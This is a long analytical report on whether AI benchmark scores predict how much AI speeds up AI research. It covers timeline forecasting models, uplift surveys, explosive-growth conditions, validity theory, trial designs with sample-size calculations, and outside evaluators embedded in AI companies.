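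1. Extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the level required for an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. Convert that level into effective compute, a measure of capability that combines the compute used for training with the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Assume that the share of coding AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve, which has to match both an estimate of today's coding uplift and full automation at the required level.
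3. Combine the resulting coding labour with the compute available for experiments.
4. Adjust for research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
5. Use the resulting research effort to improve the algorithms, with diminishing returns. This raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The model uses the benchmark only in its first step, to help set the date of full coding automation. Today's uplift is a separate estimate, so a forecaster can't use this model to infer from a time horizon how much AI speeds up research now. The group says that only some of the other values come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

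With median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI has less effect on research before coding is fully automated. Assuming slower growth in compute and staff, accounting for the compute used in experiments, and updating the parameters each added about a year. Only 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected, so almost all of the change came from how the forecasters interpreted the scores.

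### How long a horizon is enough?

In April 2025, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% time horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The best public model then had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and they assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach each required horizon, assuming 2,000 working hours per year and ignoring any speed-up from AI.

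| Growth of the time horizon | Six weeks required | Ten years required |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

If doublings keep getting shorter in this way, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the length of the required horizon hardly affects the forecast date. Lifland gave this kind of growth a 45% probability, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. This helps explain why their time-horizon models both had a median of 2027, even though one required a horizon 80 times as long as the other.

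They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and admitted that AI might be different. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing only the parameter for this assumption can move the December model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

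In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had also shortened his doubling-time estimate from 5.5 months to four, and the update doesn't separate the two effects. A threefold difference in horizon is 1.6 doublings, so the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by six to nine months if the doubling time stayed constant at four to 5.5 months. That is up to half of the total shift, and the effect would be smaller if doublings got shorter.

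Lowering the requirement was reasonable if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its horizon had led him to expect. However, a forecast is hard to test if the forecaster reinterprets the scores whenever a new model impresses him. Forecasters also disagree about the required horizon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at horizons of one month.

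### Extrapolating uplift instead

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizons, if only someone ran a good study of it every six months. By August 2026 there was still no such series, but the AI Futures Project had started to give an uplift method the most weight anyway. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain from AI, grows exponentially. If uplift is now $U_0$, an automated coder corresponds to $U_1$, and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the automated coder arrives after

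$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. They give 21 months, or about May 2028. The table changes one of his assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
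| Current uplift is 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 |
| Required uplift is 32, as in the group's full model | 25 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

The required level matters much less than it does for time horizons that double at a constant rate. That is an improvement, but the answer now depends heavily on current uplift, which nobody has measured well.

The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Even constant exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time, because the formula subtracts 1 from the uplift, although the group argues that exaggeration matters less if it hasn't grown. If staff exaggerated by 20% both times, the true figures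 were about 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain doubled 5.8 times instead of 3.6. If they exaggerated by 50%, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the earlier uplift was below 1, so a doubling time can't be calculated.

A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds the agreement somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

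An automated coder that made coding 20 times as fast would make the whole laboratory about 2.3 times as fast, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and using a Cobb-Douglas function with Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute. The group's larger speed-ups depend on AI that also improves at research taste.

Kwa's simpler model leaves out time horizons and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the December model. It applies Amdahl's law, so if AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, researcher uplift is $1/(1-f)$. Kwa assumed that $f$ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Raising $f$ from 0.5 to 0.73 would raise uplift from 2 to 3.7. He assumed that this would take a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in effective compute, or 7 to 20 months at his starting growth rates, which total about 13-fold a year.

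His median date for 99% automation of AI research is late 2032. He describes the parameters as educated guesses, partly taken from other forecasting models, so his model's broad agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

### How much a test result moves forecasts

One can also ask forecasters how a particular result would change their minds. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions, estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This would require effective compute to grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

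The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks.

One reason was that many of the forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. An expected result can't raise a forecast much, however good the test is. Suppose a forecaster thinks acceleration has a 20% chance of happening and AI has an 80% chance of passing a test. Even if acceleration were impossible without a pass, learning that AI had passed would raise her forecast only to 25%. A failure would be much more informative, because it would lower her forecast to zero.

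Some participants also doubted the benchmark itself. One thought developers might train models to do well on it, even unintentionally, without giving them broader skills. Another pointed out that the benchmark doesn't measure novelty and open-ended planning well.

METR sees the study as partial support for the idea that longer time horizons predict the automation of AI research. The superforecasters' answers fit this idea better than the experts' do. Most of the experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, so they evidently saw a large difference between beating people at month-long projects and replacing them. The study had only 18 participants, who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so a few different participants could have changed the medians substantially.

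### When acceleration sustains itself

A multiplier of 2 has very different consequences depending on whether it stays there or keeps rising as better AI produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, and $L$ is the amount of research labour. When $\beta$ is above 0, ideas get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress.

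They then add AI capabilities, $C$. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute fixed, if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures how past progress affects new progress directly, and the product measures the help from AI.

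Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the product, which is AI's contribution, is also 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms then makes new improvements arrive 1.74 times as fast. Since this is less than double, the growth rate falls by 13%. If AI's contribution rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%. Bottlenecks can lower the elasticities later, so the acceleration may not last.

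Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data by measuring capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They calculate that the condition holds only if each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, so the condition is not yet met. If the index rises 15 points a year, productivity would grow about eightfold a year at 15% per point, but 3.6-fold at 9%.

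The 9% is based on the uplift engineers report, so errors in those reports carry over to it. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The paper also cites evidence that the gain per point has been increasing. Even if the threshold isn't met, a laboratory could already be twice as fast because of AI and still slow down if its staff and compute stopped growing.

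*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

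This is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, though it sounds much more dramatic. Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and ask what follows, whereas the 9% is an estimate of the help researchers get from today's agents. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. A benchmark could help show how fast automation is advancing, but only if its tasks represented the research that people still do.

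### Why a steady index doesn't settle the question

If AI were greatly speeding up research, we might expect general capabilities to improve faster and faster. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, then rose by roughly 14 to 16 points a year. Scores on research tasks, such as Anthropic's training-program test, climbed steeply over the same period.

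The faster growth after April 2024 is weak evidence of help from AI, because it began before agents could do much research. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that growth instead sped up because companies had started to use far more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. More compute and more researchers can also raise the index without help from AI.

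The steady growth since then doesn't rule out AI's help either, because research effort has to keep growing just to maintain the same rate of progress. Suppose effort has to triple every year, and new staff and chips increase it only 2.5-fold. If AI raises output by the remaining 20%, the index keeps rising in a straight line when its growth would otherwise have slowed.

A modest acceleration would also be hard to detect, because the effect is small and new models arrive at irregular intervals. If algorithms account for half of progress and AI makes them improve 30% faster, the index rises by about 17 points a year instead of 15, a difference of about one point after six months.

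The index's design adds another difficulty. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to the index, so a straight line already represents exponential growth in effective compute. The index also combines many kinds of test, so a large gain on research engineering may barely move it. The leading score can also hide changes within one company, as when Anthropic's own index accelerated while the industry-wide trend stayed roughly steady.

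### Predictions that can already be checked

The speed-up in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast for 2026 can be roughly compared with later estimates. Jurkovic expected that when AI first matched the best humans on RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. No published result seems to show whether AI has met their criteria for matching the best humans, which include costing no more than a person. If AI reached that level in 2026, their range looks about right or somewhat low. With Greenblatt's weights, the estimates of researcher uplift that METR staff drew from Anthropic's code would make a laboratory 30% to 80% faster.

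They also expected that agents at that level would need substantial supervision on eight-hour tasks but would sometimes complete tasks of several hours with little help. OpenAI's 2026 data on delegated tasks match this expectation well.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in August 2026 and found that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Research uplift was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Capabilities seem to have kept closer to the scenario than research uplift did, but this is weaker evidence than a failed prediction about a published score, because the group estimated the uplift figures and graded them itself.

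Some of the group's forecasts also shifted substantially, both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. By April 2026 it had moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI slowed developers down.

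METR's pilot can't be graded until 2029. The index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. If the index is treated as a measure of effective compute, that is well short of a threefold acceleration, and most of the change came before the study. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026, but thinks this probably isn't feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

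## What a test of predictive validity would need

Benchmark scores and reported research speed-up have both risen with nearly every new generation of models. Two quantities that rise over the same period are correlated even if neither affects the other, so a study would need to test whether scores predict research speed-up better than a model's release date alone does.

### Two rising series

Suppose a laboratory releases six models at equal intervals, and records each one's benchmark score and the uplift that researchers report with it:

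| Release | Score | Change in score | Uplift | Change in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | 1.1 | |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 38 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 52 | 14 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 58 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 70 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The 0.97 correlation between score and uplift is weaker evidence than it looks. Uplift rose most when the score rose least, and the correlation between the changes in score and the changes in uplift is −0.98. Numbering the releases from 1 to 6 gives a correlation with uplift of 0.99, slightly higher than the score's.

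Comparing changes from one release to the next removes the shared trend, but it works badly on real data because the change in uplift is often smaller than the error in measuring it. Comparing cases from the same period works better.

A test could compare the time researchers save on different types of task. Suppose a new model raises the score on speeding up training code from 40 to 80, and the score on interpreting results only from 40 to 45. If the scores are valid, the time saved should increase much more for speeding up training code than for interpreting results. Hiring and general enthusiasm for AI affect both kinds of work in the same months, so they are unlikely to explain a large difference between the two.

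A test could also compare teams, since those whose work resembles the benchmark should gain more from the same model than others. Some teams are more skilled or more enthusiastic about AI, so the comparison should use each team's change from its own earlier output.

Comparing models from about the same time is useful when tests show different gaps between them. Anthropic's Model 2 was barely ahead of the company's earlier models on Anthropic's general capability index, but far ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench. The index suggests that Model 2 would help researchers slightly more, while CoBench suggests that it would help much more. Giving Model 2 and Mythos 5 to different researchers in the same month could show which test better predicts how much a model helps researchers.

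### From a score to a justified conclusion

Psychologists have long had to justify conclusions from exam and intelligence-test scores, and their methods for doing so are called validity theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. They write an inference from a benchmark as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ is a set of extra assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. On this view, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same benchmark can support one conclusion and fail to support another.

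The most modest conclusion to draw from a benchmark score is that the model would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind. This conclusion is justified if the test tasks are independent of the model, are a random sample of the tasks in question, and are numerous enough. Research benchmarks can fail to meet even these conditions. Developers may have trained on published tasks, nobody drew the tasks at random from a laboratory's work, and there are few of the longest tasks.

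Freiesleben and Zezulka describe four steps for reaching a stronger conclusion. Researchers state the conclusion exactly, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For research speed-up, the assumptions include that the AI's output is usable, that the tasks are worth delegating, and that there is enough compute for the extra experiments. If the evidence covers only engineering tasks that are easy to check, the conclusion should cover only those tasks.

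### Two validity tests that disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the validity of benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, such as GDPval. The data, taken from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, cover 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

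A structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks measure something that other benchmarks do not. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark reduced the first factor's share to 59.6%, though the interval around this reduction includes zero. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had set in advance.

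For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement. So the other benchmarks contain useful information that a single average misses, even though the structural test found only one factor. Three factors beat the average with linear methods, which predicted best, but did worse than the average with methods based on decision trees.

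The disagreement arises partly because the tests differ in how strict they are. A second factor counts only if it is larger than random data would produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations, whereas even a small improvement in prediction can be detectable. Zhu concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed.

Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, so the shared trend is large in real data too. Zhu also cites a study of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. A benchmark can therefore pass a test of ranking and still give a badly wrong estimate of the size of a gain.

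Zhu's method applies to research tasks better than the results do. The twelve benchmarks cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and customer service, and the tests only predict scores from other scores. A laboratory's speed-up is a criterion outside the benchmarks, and Zhu says a leaderboard can't supply one. But a study of research speed-up could copy Zhu's date adjustment, predictions of results not used to fit the model, and thresholds fixed in advance. Zhu reports that two hypotheses missed those thresholds, one by a tenth of a percentage point.

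### Designs that could work

Zhu points out that a leaderboard can't separate real improvement from everything else that changes over time, because that would require testing an older and a newer model at the same time under the same conditions. A laboratory can run this comparison with its own staff.

An AI company could randomly choose which teams get a new model first, then compare them with the teams still using the old one. This would measure what the new model adds to real work, including any gain from choosing different tasks. Few people should refuse to take part, since everyone would still have some AI. But teams share code and chips, which can distort the comparison. Suppose the new model makes the early teams 1.5 times as productive, and the tools they build make the waiting teams 1.2 times as productive. The measured gain would be only 1.25 times. If the early teams instead took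 chips from the waiting teams and slowed them to 0.9 times their old output, the measured gain would be 1.67 times. A delay of a few weeks may also end before people have learned to use the new model. Anthropic could run such a trial by extending its 14-day wait for a random half of its teams.

If a study assigns fixed research tasks to some people with AI and others without it, participants can't choose tasks that suit one condition. AI agents can also attempt the same tasks alone, so a single study can compare their scores with the speed-up people get from AI on each task. Chan and colleagues suggest that in principle any AI research benchmark could be used this way. The results may not apply to a laboratory if the chosen tasks are tidier than its own work or need less unwritten context. Fixed tasks also exclude any gain from using AI to do different work. Results from different years are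 hard to compare because the participants differ.

METR considered several changes to its trial design after many developers in its second trial refused to work without AI. One is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then can't hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and over several weeks the trial could capture changes in what people choose to do. But METR expects that more people would refuse to take part at all. Randomising people between an old model and a new one would avoid much of that problem.

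METR also suggests shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Someone who won't give up agents for three months might give them up for two days. A shorter trial measures the same thing as a longer one and has less selection bias, but it leaves out long projects. It could also exaggerate the speed-up, because people who haven't written code by hand for a year may be slower on those two days than they would be after some practice.

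A forecast registered before a model's release needs no control group. The forecaster records both the uplift implied by the score and the uplift implied by the trend, and the release is informative when these differ. If the seventh model in the invented series scores only 60, a straight line fitted to the scores gives an uplift of about 1.8, while extending the trend gives 2.2. The method fails if the forecaster defines the outcome vaguely or nobody measures it well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and that METR found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. This doesn't clearly show that the forecast was wrong, because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI, and its figure covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks. A registered forecast would have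 specified which quantity was being predicted.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Completion times vary widely, so researchers usually analyse their logarithms. If a trial compares two groups and the true speed-up is $S$, the number of tasks it needs in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln S)^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the log completion times. The two numbers in the bracket correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, so the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The table uses an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.8, which means about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one.

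| True speed-up | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 1,100 |
| 1.2 | About 300 |
| 1.5 | About 60 |
| 2 | About 21 |

A test could detect a large effect cheaply, with 42 two-hour tasks. These would take at most 84 hours, which would cost $12,600 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial, or $42,000 at $500 an hour. Adjusting for people's forecasts of how long each task will take would reduce the number of tasks needed, by about a third if forecasts and actual times have a correlation of 0.6.

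Compliance is a much bigger obstacle. Suppose AI makes half of a group's tasks 1.2 times as fast and the other half 3.3 times as fast, for a typical speed-up of about 2. If participants withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a speed-up of only 1.2, and more data would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. If participants instead submit every task but secretly use AI on 30% of those they should do without it, the measured speed-up falls from 2 to about 1.6.

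Randomising people instead of individual tasks requires a larger trial because each person's results tend to be similar across tasks. If each person does ten tasks and differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in results, the trial needs 2.8 times as many tasks. Detecting a twofold speed-up then takes at least six people in each group, and detecting a 20% speed-up takes about 85.

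A test of predictive validity must also compare speed-ups, for example between tasks with high and low benchmark scores. This takes four groups, because each kind of task must be done both with and without AI. Distinguishing a twofold speed-up from a fourfold one takes about 42 tasks per group. Distinguishing a twofold speed-up from a 2.4-fold one takes about 600, so sample size again becomes a serious limit. The smallest informative study would use tasks or models for which the benchmark predicts very different speed-ups.

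### Measuring what happens to the laboratory

A trial on tasks can't show how fast a whole laboratory moves. The best existing measurement of that is METR's assessment of Anthropic, but it relies on an index made from benchmark scores, so using it to check whether benchmarks predict progress is partly circular. The result also varies with the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternatives, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae adds METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. A benchmark-based forecast of 1.5 could look too high or too low depending on which estimate is used.

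Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. These five would help most with measuring the outcome:

| Metric | What it would add | Who could collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | How much less compute a given level of performance takes each year | Mainly the laboratory | Doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement |
| Researcher time allocation | The share of time that goes to coding, checking and deciding | The laboratory, perhaps with software built by outsiders | Misses thinking away from the screen and raises privacy concerns |
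| Compute distribution | How many chips go to agents, experiments and customers | The laboratory; outsiders can make rough estimates | Also changes with demand and business strategy |
| Capital share of research spending | The weight of compute relative to staff | The laboratory's accountants | Also changes with chip prices and larger training runs |
| Researcher headcount | How much of the extra output comes from hiring | The laboratory; outsiders can make rough estimates | Also depends on funding and the job market |

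Compute efficiency is the closest measure to the outcome. If a model needs half as much compute as last year's to reach the same score, efficiency has doubled. Efficiency still uses benchmarks to define the level of performance, but unlike a rise in the score, it accounts for the compute the laboratory used. Chan and colleagues warn that scaling up training can also raise measured efficiency, since some algorithmic improvements save much more compute at larger scales.

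Data on how researchers spend their time would replace assumptions like Kwa's that coding took half of it before AI. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses an AI model to classify what is on a researcher's screen. It could separate time spent writing code from time spent reviewing an agent's code, which people may find hard to recall accurately in a survey. The software would have to run before and after a new model arrives, since nobody can reconstruct later how researchers spent their time before it.

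The capital share is

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}}$$

If a laboratory keeps its costs as low as it can, the capital share of its spending is a rough guide to how much its progress depends on compute rather than people. Earlier estimates of the weight on researchers range from 0.19 to 0.55, and data on the capital share could narrow that range. Data on how laboratories distribute their compute would show whether running agents leaves fewer chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues rate compute usage as highly sensitive because competitors could use it to learn about a laboratory's resources and productivity. They therefore suggest that governments collect data on compute usage and the capital share confidentially and publish industry totals.

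Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues regard this as a weakness for early warning, but it is not a drawback in a test of predictive validity, which compares earlier scores with later outcomes. A harder problem is that a single task that only people can do may hold back progress even while every metric shows more automation. Automating that task could then greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

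Some of this information may reach regulators anyway. Delaney and colleagues explain that laws in California and New York require large developers to report on risks from internal use of their models. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must also describe how they use a model to develop other models. The two state laws let companies decide much of what to include, so Delaney and colleagues recommend adding measures of how much models contribute to real research.

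### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside them. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could see scores for unreleased models, register forecasts based on those scores, and check them against records of time and compute. By the end of that month, the largest American AI companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

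Anthropic has moved faster than OpenAI on outside evaluation. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising contracts with assessors that month. OpenAI had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

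It is still unclear how much evaluators will be able to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over full reports, only the removal of confidential information. Evaluators' financial ties to the companies are also a concern. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such ties.

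METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic is an example of what this kind of access can produce. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from it, in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews. McCandlish defends the heavy redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

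An evaluator could test predictive validity while keeping the scores, chips and methods secret. It could publish only what it forecast before each release, what it measured afterwards, and how well a simple trend would have predicted that measurement. Outsiders would still have to trust the measurements, but they could see whether the benchmark improved on the trend. Depositing each forecast with a third party would make it hard to alter later.

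### Results that would count

The strongest evidence for predictive validity would be a curve, fitted to older models, that correctly forecasts how much a newer model speeds up work. Suppose the curve predicts that people with the new model will work twice as fast as those with the old one, while the trend predicts 1.3 times as fast. A trial with 60 tasks in each group then measures 1.9, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.5, which includes the curve's prediction but excludes the trend's. Several such successes, on different kinds of task and at more than one laboratory, would justify using benchmark scores to forecast task speed-up. Using them to forecast a laboratory's pace would require similar success in predicting compute efficiency or another measure of overall progress.

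Benchmark scores that passed only part of the test would still have narrower uses. If scores predict which tasks get faster but not by how much, a team can use them to decide what to delegate. If they predict task speed-up but not compute efficiency, they can help estimate how much time researchers save, but they are a poor guide to the laboratory's progress.

It would count against a benchmark's predictive validity if models released at the same time had very different scores but sped up research equally, or if, over many releases, forecasts based on scores were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. It would also count against it if the curve relating scores to speed-up had to change with every generation of models, even if each version fit past data perfectly.

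A study that finds no relationship could also have missed a real one. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case in sociology, where models predicted young people's life outcomes poorly and researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. They would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or data that lacks important facts. A trial with 20 tasks in each group, or one in which every model scores between 90% and 95%, would similarly provide little evidence about whether benchmarks predict faster research.
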